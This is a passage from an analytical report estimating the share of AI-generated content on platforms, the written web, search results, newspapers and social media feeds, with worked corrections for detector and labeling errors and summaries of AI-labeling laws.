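A researcher who knows what share of AI posts a platform labels can use the correction from the previous section, with that share in place of sensitivity. Suppose the platform labels one in three AI posts and never labels a human-made post. If 80 of 1,000 posts in a sample have an AI label, the sample contains 80 / (1/3) = 240 AI posts, or 24%.

Meta and YouTube have also labelled some human-made posts as AI, according to AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it*. If the platform wrongly labels 1% of human-made posts, the estimate becomes (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.333 − 0.01), or about 22%. If only 20 posts had labels, the same correction would halve the estimate, from 6% to 3%.

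The correction assumes that the platform labels AI posts in the sample at the same rate as those in the audit, and this assumption often fails. If a platform behaved like LinkedIn and labelled everything made with Google's and OpenAI's tools but nothing made with other tools, an audit with equal numbers of items from Google, OpenAI and Meta would find a label rate of 67%. The next table applies that rate to three samples of 1,000 posts, each with 200 AI posts.

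| AI posts from Google or OpenAI tools | AI posts from other tools | Posts labelled | Corrected estimate | True AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 67 | 133 | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 140 | 60 | 9% | 20% |
| 180 | 20 | 180 | 27% | 20% |

The corrected estimate is right only if people use the tools in the same proportions as the auditor did. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because real feeds probably include a lot of content from tools that add no mark, which an audit like Indicator's leaves out. Voluntary declarations push the estimate up, and may partly explain why AI Forensics found a higher label rate on TikTok than Indicator did.

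Whether uploaders declare their use of AI depends on what they could lose by doing so. In August 2026 Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its feed of short videos, and LinkedIn has introduced software that reduces the reach of AI-generated posts, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026). Uploaders who want an audience now have a reason to hide their use of AI, so a label rate measured before such a change may be too high for content uploaded after it.

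A sounder method is to check some of the unlabelled posts. In the sample of 1,000 posts with 80 labels, a researcher could closely examine 200 of the 920 unlabelled posts, chosen at random. If 30 of them are AI-generated, the estimate for all 920 is 138. Adding the 80 labelled posts gives 218, or about 22% of the sample. This method needs no assumption about which tools people used, but the researcher has to judge the 200 posts correctly.

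### Judging by eye

Studies of social feeds often rely on people to look at each post and judge whether it is AI-generated. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* cites research in which realistic AI images deceived even careful observers. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* used a human study to identify generated videos that viewers found hard to tell from real ones, and detectors struggled with the same videos. People checking a detector's work will therefore tend to miss the same videos it does.

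Coders make errors, so their counts need correcting just as a detector's do. If the coders who found 30 AI posts among the 200 unlabelled ones recognise 60% of AI posts and wrongly flag 5% of real ones, the corrected AI share of the unlabelled posts is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 18%, and the total for the whole sample rises from 22% to 25%. If they wrongly flag 15% of real posts, all 30 could be mistakes and the total could be as low as 8%. Agreement between coders does not show which error rate is correct, because two people can fall for the same convincing fake.

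Coders can classify images and clips more reliably if they look at evidence beyond the content itself. AI Forensics found that accounts specialising in automated AI posts had produced over 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok search results. A coder who opens an account and sees hundreds of similar clips has much stronger evidence than a single clip provides. Yu and colleagues went further and did not add any image to their AI set based on appearance alone. That standard suits a test collection, but few ordinary posts have a fact check or a documented original, so using it in a feed study would leave most posts unclassified.

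### What the law requires

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and deepfakes also need a label. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Content from before 2 August needs no mark, so old material will stay unmarked (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, 2026).

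China began enforcing its AI labeling rules on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden labels in a file's metadata, and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. People who post AI content must also declare it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The chatbot company Zhipu AI responded by adding a notice to its answers and a disclaimer to any text that users copy, as Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported. Hidden labels in metadata are as easy to lose as C2PA records, so they may not survive much sharing outside the platforms that check for them.

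California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and covers images, video and audio but not text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that an amendment of 30 September, effective immediately, extended the law from systems with more than a million monthly users to any publicly accessible system, with a few exemptions. Companies must embed a hidden disclosure where technically feasible, but they no longer have to offer users a visible one. They must also provide a free tool that checks whether their own system created or altered an item.

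California's rules will also apply to large platforms from 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies an item as AI-generated, and not knowingly remove it where they can technically avoid doing so. These duties cover only data that follows widely adopted standards, but they would still prevent the failure that explains much of the table of platforms, in which a platform did not read or display the record a file carried.

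Once those duties apply, researchers could count the marked items in a sample of posts and treat the result as a minimum for the AI share. They could not treat the rest as human-made, since some developers will ignore the law and screenshots can remove the marks. Researchers may later be able to estimate a maximum too, because from 2028 makers of cameras and recorders must let users include disclosures in what they capture, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If 12 of 100 pictures carried an AI mark and 30 carried an unaltered camera record, the AI share would be between 12% and 70%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but it would narrow as more devices and generators add records.

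In the meantime, the laws make trends harder to interpret. A jump in labelled posts in early 2027 could come from more AI content or from platforms starting to display records they had ignored. Separating the two will require label audits from before and after the change.

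## How much of the written web is AI-generated

Researchers can estimate the AI-generated share of published content better for the written web than for images, video or audio, because public archives hold both old and new pages and text stays intact when copied. Their estimates still range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because the studies sampled different kinds of pages.

### The main studies

Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in total. They scored the whole body text of every page, however short. Their 10% and 35% figures come from the July 2026 snapshot.

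Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 web archive snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-connected sites, so they sampled those sites more heavily and reweighted the results to match the archive. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that the AI-generated share rose from about 2% in December 2021 to 24% in August 2026.

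Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages over time. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 pages that the Archive had first saved that month, with at most one page per site. By mid-2025, their detector classified about 35% of the newly saved pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The highest figures come from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and so has a commercial interest in which articles do well. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) ran 55,400 English articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 through three AI detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and averaged their results. It classified 49.6% of articles from the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% of those from the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-written.

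*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole websites instead of pages. It ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages of prose from each site, then trained a simple classifier to judge from the spread of the scores whether AI had written most of the site. In tests, the classifier mislabelled 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. It classed 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly AI-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. He and colleagues consider these figures minimums because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. The 2.0% may be too high, though, because few people had used ChatGPT by late 2022 and the figure is about 16 times the false positive rate measured on sites from 2014.

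| Study | What it sampled | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any length | Pages that AI wrote or substantially edited | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters | Pages with any AI-generated or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
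| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | The same | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites, one page each | AI-generated or AI-assisted pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles of at least 100 words | Articles that AI mainly wrote | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and colleagues | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Sites that AI mostly wrote | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

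### Why the figures differ

The age of the pages matters most, because the 10% and 24% describe pages that have accumulated over time, while Graphite and Dolezal and colleagues measured newly published ones. The period also matters for newer pages. Pew's 35% covers everything dated since November 2022, including pages from 2023, when AI's share was still climbing, while Graphite's 49.9% covers three months of 2026. Graphite put the share at 36% one year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two, so its average over the whole period is roughly 40%, which is about 5 points above Pew's figure instead of 15.

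Page type probably explains much of the remaining gap between Pew's and Graphite's estimates. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that Pew included forums, home pages and category pages, where people seldom use AI to write. Graphite included only pages whose code identifies them as articles and that its own software classified as articles or lists.

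Page type may also explain why Dolezal and colleagues found an AI share of 35% for the same months of 2025 in which Graphite found about half. They accepted any page with a long enough paragraph but excluded web addresses with more than three levels, which would drop many articles deep inside large sites. They also counted a page as new when the Archive first saved it, though some of those pages may have been online for years, which would lower the AI share.

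He and colleagues count sites rather than pages, so a site with a million automatically generated pages counts as much as a dog-walking service's site with 15. If AI-written sites tend to publish more pages than others, the AI share of pages is higher than the AI share of sites.

Visokay and colleagues estimate an AI share of 24% across all the pages they studied, but the share varies by language. It is 32.8% for English-only pages (36% of the total), 20.2% for pages in English and another language (25%), and 17.0% for pages with no English (37%). A study that sampled only pages in English would therefore report a share about 9 percentage points higher than the estimate for all languages. Part of the difference may arise because detectors miss more AI text in languages other than English.

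Setting a minimum page length also raises the estimate, because AI text is more common on long pages. Visokay and colleagues estimated an AI share of 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more, 16.7% for pages of 150 to 299 words and 15.2% for shorter ones. They assumed that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, so part of the gap may come from AI text that detectors missed on short pages.

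The link between a page's length and whether it is AI-generated matters because intake depends on the number of words read. The AI share is 24% when each page counts once. If the short, medium and long pages average 100, 220 and 800 words, weighting them by length raises the share to 28%. It would be lower for a reader who stops halfway through long pages.

Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.1% to 2.0% of the AI articles in its tests. Correcting for the average error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers Graphite's estimate only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. Graphite did not test articles that AI drafted and people then rewrote, so the error rate on those is unknown.

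### Two figures for English pages from one archive

Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% are harder to reconcile, because both describe the stock of English pages in Common Crawl and depend on Open Pangram. The snapshots are a month apart, which accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap at the current rate of growth. Error correction does not explain the gap either, because the corrected and uncorrected shares differ by only about one point at the error rates that Visokay and colleagues' model fits to recent English pages.

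Differences in which pages each study counted explain more than half of the gap between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters, which are about 42% of what the archive captures, while Pew set no minimum. Pew's "English-language" pages may also include pages that the archive records as having English and another language.

| English pages included | AI share |
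|---|---|
| English-only pages with at least 500 characters | 32.8% |
| Adding pages in English and another language | 27.6% |
| Adding shorter pages, if none contain AI text | 16.0% |
| Pew's result | 10% |

Visokay and colleagues made a similar comparison and concluded that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it.

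The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams prepared and scored the text. Bestvater and colleagues ran the detector on all the body text of a page, which normally includes menus, notices and footers, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first. If a page has 300 words of AI-written product description and 500 words of human-written menus and legal notices, the human-written part may lower the score below the cut-off. He and colleagues found a similar effect with Binoculars. Their classifier missed 13.7% of AI-written sites when they used every English page, but 1.5% after they removed short pages, pages without proper prose and pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the site.

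Pew's cut-off also appears to be stricter. Before ChatGPT, Pew's procedure flagged about 1% of pages. Visokay and colleagues' procedure flagged 4.5% of their English-only pages from before 2022, a sample that overrepresents well-connected sites. Reweighting by site type lowers that to about 3%, and also including short pages, counted as unflagged, lowers it to just under 2%. A procedure that flags half as many human pages will usually miss more AI text.

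If the true AI share of Pew's pages is 16%, its procedure would have to catch a little over half of the AI pages to arrive at 10%. That is plausible, since Open Pangram caught only 72% of fully AI-generated test texts, even without menus around them. Visokay and colleagues' model probably also mislabels some human writing, because it labels a little text from 2019 as AI-generated. So the AI share is probably between 10% and 20% for all English pages, and near a third for English pages with a substantial passage of text. The second figure is more relevant to reading, because people read little on a page with 50 words.

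### A plateau and an acceleration

The AI share of all pages has grown faster since early 2025, and Pew's data also show this acceleration. In Bestvater and colleagues' six-month averages, the flagged share of .com pages rose by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025 and by 3.9 points over the following year. The plateau that Graphite found in new articles with each of its three detectors does not explain this acceleration.

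A simple model shows what would have to change for both findings to be true. If new pages replace a fixed fraction of the archive each year, then

annual rise = replacement rate × (AI share of new pages − AI share of all pages)

The AI share of English-only pages rose by 6.7 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and averaged about 9% over that period. If AI wrote about 34% of new pages in those years, a rough average of Graphite's figures, the replacement rate was 6.7 / (34 − 9), or 27% a year. From January 2025 to August 2026, the share rose by 10.8 points a year and averaged about 24%. If AI wrote half of new pages in this second period, the replacement rate must have been 42% a year. If the rate stayed at 27%, AI must have written about 64% of new pages.

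The replacement rate could have changed, because Common Crawl altered its crawling policy during these years to combat link spam. Owners could also have used AI to rewrite old pages, which would increase the amount of AI text without adding new pages. But in a March 2026 archive, Graphite's detectors flagged as AI-generated fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release. So owners must rarely have rewritten old articles with AI, or must have changed the date when they did.

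A more likely explanation is that AI-generated text has spread to pages that Graphite does not sample. Graphite includes only pages with a readable date, which excludes most of the web. He et al. describe AI website builders that produce a whole site from a short prompt, and found that sites written mostly by AI are more likely than others to sell goods and services. Company and product pages often have no publication date.

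Detector errors may also inflate the acceleration. Pages in English and another language make up only a quarter of pages but account for nearly half of the acceleration, when each language group's change in growth is weighted by its share of pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, so any change in its error rate would matter most there. However, growth also sped up on English-only pages, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year, and the detector's false positive rate on them is much lower.

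Word counts provide a check that doesn't rely on AI detectors, but the results are mixed. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", appeared about 26 times per 10,000 words in both early 2024 and early 2026. That fits a plateau in AI-generated text, but em dashes more than doubled over the same period, from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Newer models may use fewer of the listed words and more em dashes.

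### Where AI text is most common

Both Pew and Visokay and colleagues found far more AI text on commercial sites than on government and university sites.

| Type of address | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .net | not reported | 20.4% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The order is the same in both studies, but the AI share of .com pages is about 12 times that of .gov pages in Pew's data and 5 times in Visokay and colleagues'. The low figures are the least certain. Pew's 0.8% for .gov is based on 5 flagged pages out of 669. Visokay and colleagues' model already put the AI share of .gov pages at about 1.8% in December 2021, when it must have been close to zero. If that error persists, the true figure for August 2026 is nearer 4%.

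Differences in language, length and connectedness account for only part of the gap. When Visokay and colleagues gave every type of address the same mix of these characteristics, the .com share fell to 26.4% and the .gov share rose to 7.5%. The .gov figure relies heavily on the model's predictions, because few government pages have some combinations of these characteristics.

AI text is also concentrated on poorly connected sites. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by how well connected they are, and the AI share was 11.6% in the best-connected tier and 27.5% in the least-connected. The gap barely changed when they adjusted for language, length and type of address. The two least-connected tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a pizza restaurant and a financial planner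 in Argentina. Most of these sites presumably have few readers, so growth there adds much more to the supply of AI text than to people's intake of it.

### Using links as a stand-in for audience

Nobody publishes visitor numbers for every site, so researchers sometimes use links to estimate popularity instead. PageRank, the measure behind the six tiers, is based on a model of a person who moves around the web by clicking links at random. A site's score can be read as the share of time this person would spend there. A link from a popular site raises the score more than a link from an obscure one, because the person is more likely to be on the popular site.

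Visokay and colleagues define an AI share that weights pages by PageRank and describe it as a proxy for exposure. They don't report a total, but their published figures are enough to calculate a range for it.

| Tier | Share of pages | Share of PageRank | AI share, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 4.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Second | 5.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Third to fifth | 52.7% | 38.4% | between 13.2% and 27.5% |
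| Least connected | 38.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

Multiplying each tier's AI share by its share of PageRank and adding the results gives a weighted AI share between 16% and 21%. The true value is probably near 19%, because the third to fifth tiers must average about 22% for the overall figure to be 24%. The weights are averages over all 71 snapshots, so they fit August 2026 only approximately.

Weighting by links lowers the AI share by only about 5 points. Weighting by visits could change it much more, because people don't follow links at random. They use search engines, apps and bookmarks, and they return to the same few sites. The best-connected tier includes WordPress.org and Wix, which provide software for building websites. They probably rank highly partly because many sites built with their tools link back to them, but few people read their pages for information. Each page also gets its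 whole site's score, so a rarely visited page on a famous site counts as well connected. Sites that block crawlers or require a login, including many major social media platforms, are missing.

### What search engines show

Search results are closer to what people read than an archive is. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* used a detector made by the company Surfer to check the English articles in the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. The detector classified 14% of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those in first place. When an AI-generated and a human-written article ranked for the same search term, the human-written one tended to rank higher.

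The true shares are probably lower still. The same detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Correcting for this gives about 10% for all ranked articles and 3% for those ranked first, assuming the detector wrongly flags highly ranked articles at the same rate as others.

As with Deezer's uploads and streams, comparing these shares with Graphite's 50% for new articles would exaggerate the gap, because search results also include older articles. The AI share of all articles online is a better base. An earlier Graphite study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, which used the Surfer detector, allows a rough estimate of it. The study covered 43,000 articles dated from January 2020 to May 2025, of which 15,894 predate ChatGPT. If AI generated about 40% of the rest, it generated about a quarter of the whole set. With a quarter as the base, a 10% AI share of search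 results would mean that an AI article appears about a third as often as a human-written one. With 50% as the base, it would appear about a ninth as often. Search results also include articles from before 2020, so even a third may be too low.

The share also varies by subject. Articles that were more than 90% AI-generated made up 4.5% of search results for food and 4.7% for news, but 13.3% for cryptocurrency and 14.1% for productivity. People who search mainly for recipes will therefore see less AI text than people who search for business advice.

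Two studies of Microsoft's search engine Bing are less reassuring. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched for the titles of 2,000 articles from the how-to site wikiHow. Of the sites in the top 20 results that had enough text to classify, about 10% were mostly AI-written, compared with 4.3% in a random sample of the web. The AI-written sites did not rank significantly lower than others. But the random sample included many older sites, and 10.1% of the sites that first appeared in it in 2024 or 2025 were mostly AI-written. Bing may therefore favour newer sites, or how-to questions may attract people who publish AI text for search traffic.

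He et al. repeated the exercise in 2025 with 10,000 wikiHow titles. They could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared in the results, because the others had too few suitable pages. They classed 13.6% of those 18,169 sites as mostly AI-written, which is about 4% of all the sites that appeared. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20. If the AI-written sites were evenly spread across searches, they would need to make up only about 5% of results to produce that figure.

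The difference between Google and Bing may be real, but the studies also used different search terms, detectors and units. All of them date from 2025, and the AI share of English-only pages has roughly doubled since January of that year, so current search results may contain more AI text than any of these figures indicate. None of these counts include the AI-generated summaries that search engines now show above the results.

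### Newspapers and Wikipedia

Newspapers use much less AI text than the web as a whole, even when only new articles are compared. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used Pangram to check 186,000 articles from the online editions of 1,500 US newspapers, and found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of those published in summer 2025. Graphite put AI's share of new English articles at around half in the same period, even though it counted only articles that AI had mainly written.

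The 9% figure counts every article equally, regardless of how many people read it. AI text was more common in small local papers, which have fewer readers than national ones, and in subjects such as weather and technology, so the average newspaper reader's exposure was probably below 9%. Opinion pieces may be an exception. Among 45,000 opinion pieces from the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, AI text was 6.4 times as likely as in the same papers' news articles, and many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures.

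Readers would seldom know that AI had been used. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. Surveys that ask people how much AI-written news they read will therefore miss most of it.

According to Visokay and colleagues, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) did a similar study of new English Wikipedia articles, using GPTZero and Binoculars with cut-offs that flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The result is a lower bound on the AI-generated share of new articles. Most Wikipedia articles are older than ChatGPT, so the AI share of what readers see is probably well below the share among new articles, unless editors have used AI to revise the older ones.

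## How much of social media feeds is AI-generated

Researchers can study a saved copy of a web page because everyone who opens it sees much the same thing, but a platform's software picks the posts in a social media feed for one person at one moment, and nobody else may ever see the same list. Recent figures for AI's share of feeds differ even more than those for the web. AI wrote 4.4% of the Reddit posts and replies of at least 50 words in a 2026 dataset described by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts the AI share of the first 500 videos that TikTok showed to one new account in May 2026 at 59%.

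### Why feeds are hard to measure

No public archive stores feeds the way Common Crawl stores web pages. Meta says different people seldom see the same content in Facebook's Feed, so recording one person's feed reveals little about another person's. People also do most of their scrolling in phone apps, which are harder for researchers to record than pages in a browser.

Many posts are too short for text detectors. X's standard limit is 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, and Open Pangram needs at least 50 words. And only the platforms know how often and for how long they showed each post to each person. Some display view counts on public posts, but none of the studies below had a random sample of views.

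Researchers have used several designs to get around these obstacles, and each estimates something different.

| Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Sampling posts from an archive | Supply share |
| Checking the top results for a hashtag | AI share of what people see if they search for that hashtag |
| Opening a new account and recording its feed | Exposure share of one new user |
| Ranking channels by views | Audience of the most popular AI channels, without a share |
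| Collecting platforms' own disclosures | Usually a count of AI items, without a total to divide it by |
| Scoring posts in volunteers' browsers | Something close to the volunteers' exposure share |

### Long posts on Reddit

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected the posts and comments made from January 2022 to December 2024 in 51 large subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. They ran Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that, like Binoculars, scores a text by how predictable it is, and counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%.

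AI-generated comments were rare in most Reddit communities. Their share of the long comments posted each month peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers, 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience, all in 2023, and never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. These figures don't measure how much of what people read was AI-generated.

The strict cut-off makes the figures low, and relaxing it from 99% to 95% doubles the estimate. But the figure for r/teenagers may be too high, because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these early comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and they suspect older text generators wrote them. But repetitive text is very predictable, so this kind of detector could flag it even if a person wrote it.

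La Cava and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who ran a trained detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-generated. Sun and colleagues put the share at roughly 40% on Medium and Quora, where people publish articles and answers, so the Reddit figure is a poor guide to other platforms.

On Reddit, about 2% of active users posted all the comments flagged as AI-generated, and detectors flagged between 10% and 40% of what those users wrote. How much AI-generated text a reader sees therefore depends heavily on whether those users are active in the threads the reader reads.

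### Posts that people scroll past

The closest measurement of exposure to AI text comes from Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company. In April 2026 it launched a Chrome extension that scores posts as users scroll past them. Some users agreed to share their results, and in July the company published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts from five platforms. Pangram classified 13.8% of them as fully AI-generated, according to PPC Land. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares by post length.

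| Platform | Fully AI-generated, 50–250 words | Fully AI-generated, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

LinkedIn made up about a third of the posts scanned and 62% of those flagged as AI-generated. These figures imply that about 26% of everything scanned on LinkedIn was flagged, which is lower than either LinkedIn figure in the table. The table may leave out comments, which are AI-generated less often than posts.

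Pangram found that 4.4% of the Reddit content it scanned was AI-generated. Comments lowered this figure, because they were 72% of the content and people wrote 98.1% of them. Of the posts that start a thread, 11.6% were AI-generated, so someone who skims only those posts would see about two and a half times the overall share.

This design comes close to measuring exposure because it includes only posts that volunteers scrolled to. But Pangram counted each post once, even if many volunteers saw it, so viral posts are underweighted. If they are less often AI-generated than other posts, the true exposure share is lower than 13.8%. This probably matters less than who the volunteers are, since their feeds overlap so little.

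Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector care more about AI content and are more likely to block or mute those who post it. That is plausible, but the bias could go the other way. People whose feeds are already full of AI text have the most reason to install a detector, and people who use LinkedIn for work may be more likely to hear of one. The extension also records only browsing in Chrome, so it misses the phone apps.

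The 50-word minimum matters most on X, where it leaves out nearly all ordinary-length posts. If longer posts were a fifth of what a person scrolls past there, and 10% of those were AI-generated, they would add 2 percentage points to the AI share of that person's feed. The AI share of the other four-fifths would still be unknown.

AI's share of X is higher when measured by words instead of by posts. Pangram's overall AI share for X is 10%, which implies that about one in twenty scanned posts had more than 250 words. If those long posts average 500 words and the others 100, AI wrote about 13% of the words. AI's share of the words people read would match that figure only if they read long posts to the end.

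Counting AI-assisted text nearly doubles the measured AI share of X's articles, a format for long pieces. Pangram classified 23.9% of them as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as AI-assisted.

### A million LinkedIn posts

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of LinkedIn, found a lower AI share than Pangram's volunteers saw. EditLens classified 23.2% of 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026 as "AI-generated", its highest class.

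The model also classified 6.6% of LinkedIn posts from 2012 to 2022 as AI-generated, which must be errors. If the model detects every AI-generated post, the Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the share to about 18%. If it detects only 70%, the corrected share is about 26%. The older posts came from a different data provider, so they may differ from the newer ones in other ways.

Wu and colleagues' result seems to fall somewhere between a supply share and an exposure share. They began with a random sample of posts from a commercial database, then added other posts that the people who wrote them had recently written, commented on or reacted to. A post that many people reacted to had more chances of entering the data. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, which is probably far more than most LinkedIn posts get.

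PPC Land reports a much higher figure from the detector company Originality.ai, which in January 2026 classified 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI". The posts came from 99 influential profiles, so the sample describes people with large followings and is weak evidence about other users. Correcting for the 9% false positive rate that Emi and Spero measured would still leave about 49%.

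### Videos that people find by searching

Text detectors don't work on video, so most studies of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube rely on people's judgment. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) is the AI Forensics audit whose label rates appeared earlier. The researchers used new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags on topics such as history, health, the pope and Donald Trump. Two people independently judged whether each of the top 30 results was AI-generated, without seeing its caption or labels.

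On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI imagery on 16 June 2025, and 161 of 690 (23%) did ten days later. A third of the AI videos in the first round mixed AI imagery with real footage. On Instagram, the figure was 19 of 690 (2.8%) based on the study's counts, although its text reports 4.9%. The Instagram results included photographs as well as videos, and Stanusch and colleagues suspect they would have found more AI in Reels, Instagram's short-video format.

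This figure is neither a supply share nor an exposure share, because the platform chose the top 30 results from a far larger number of posts, and most people watch what TikTok recommends instead of searching. The figure is also higher because the team picked some topics on which AI images had already gone viral. The wording of the search terms affected the results too. Searches for the pope returned about 37% AI imagery in Poland and 5% to 6% in Spain, partly because the Spanish hashtag #papa also brings up videos about fathers.

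In May 2026, staff at Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, looked at 10,742 videos featured on the pages of popular TikTok hashtags in 20 categories. They counted the videos they considered "AI slop", a common term for careless, mass-produced AI content. These included videos with obviously AI-generated pictures and low-quality compilations with an AI script and voice.

| TikTok category | AI slop, May 2026 |
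|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

The two studies found similar shares for history, about 29% on average in 2025 and 33.5% in 2026. For health, the share rose from about 10% to 33.8%. AI health videos may have become much more common, but Kapwing also used different hashtags, judges and countries, and those differences could explain some or all of the rise.

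Kapwing's percentages do not give a figure for TikTok as a whole, because the number of videos checked in each category does not reflect how much people watch that category. For example, 2,000 of the 10,742 videos came from the kids category. Kapwing's definition also leaves out AI videos good enough to pass as real.

### New accounts

Kapwing's staff opened new accounts to see what platforms recommend, and classified the first 500 videos in each feed. In October 2025, 104 of 500 videos on YouTube Shorts (21%) were AI-generated, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. News coverage often also cites a figure of 33% from that test, but this is the share of "brainrot", meaning nonsensical, low-quality videos that need not involve AI. In May 2026, Kapwing's staff classified 294 of 500 videos on TikTok (59%) as AI slop.

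Kapwing concludes that TikTok serves new users nearly three times as much AI slop as YouTube. But the tests were seven months apart, and AI video became better and more common in that time, which may explain part of the difference. The results do show that one platform's figure can't be used as an estimate for another. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* assumed that YouTube's 21% probably applied to TikTok and Instagram too, because the apps work in similar ways.

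These are exposure shares, but only for one new user on each platform. The 500 TikTok videos are not independent draws, because the platform chooses each one partly in response to what the account did with earlier ones. The margin of error for independent draws, about 4 percentage points either way, therefore does not apply. An account in another country or on another day could have produced a very different figure.

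Recording a feed can also change it. TikTok videos play as soon as they load, and the platform can treat watching as a sign of interest. If a reviewer lingers on a clip to decide whether AI made it, TikTok may show more clips like it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), a study of political videos, avoided this problem by having its 25 test accounts request lists of recommended videos from TikTok's servers and end the session before any video played.

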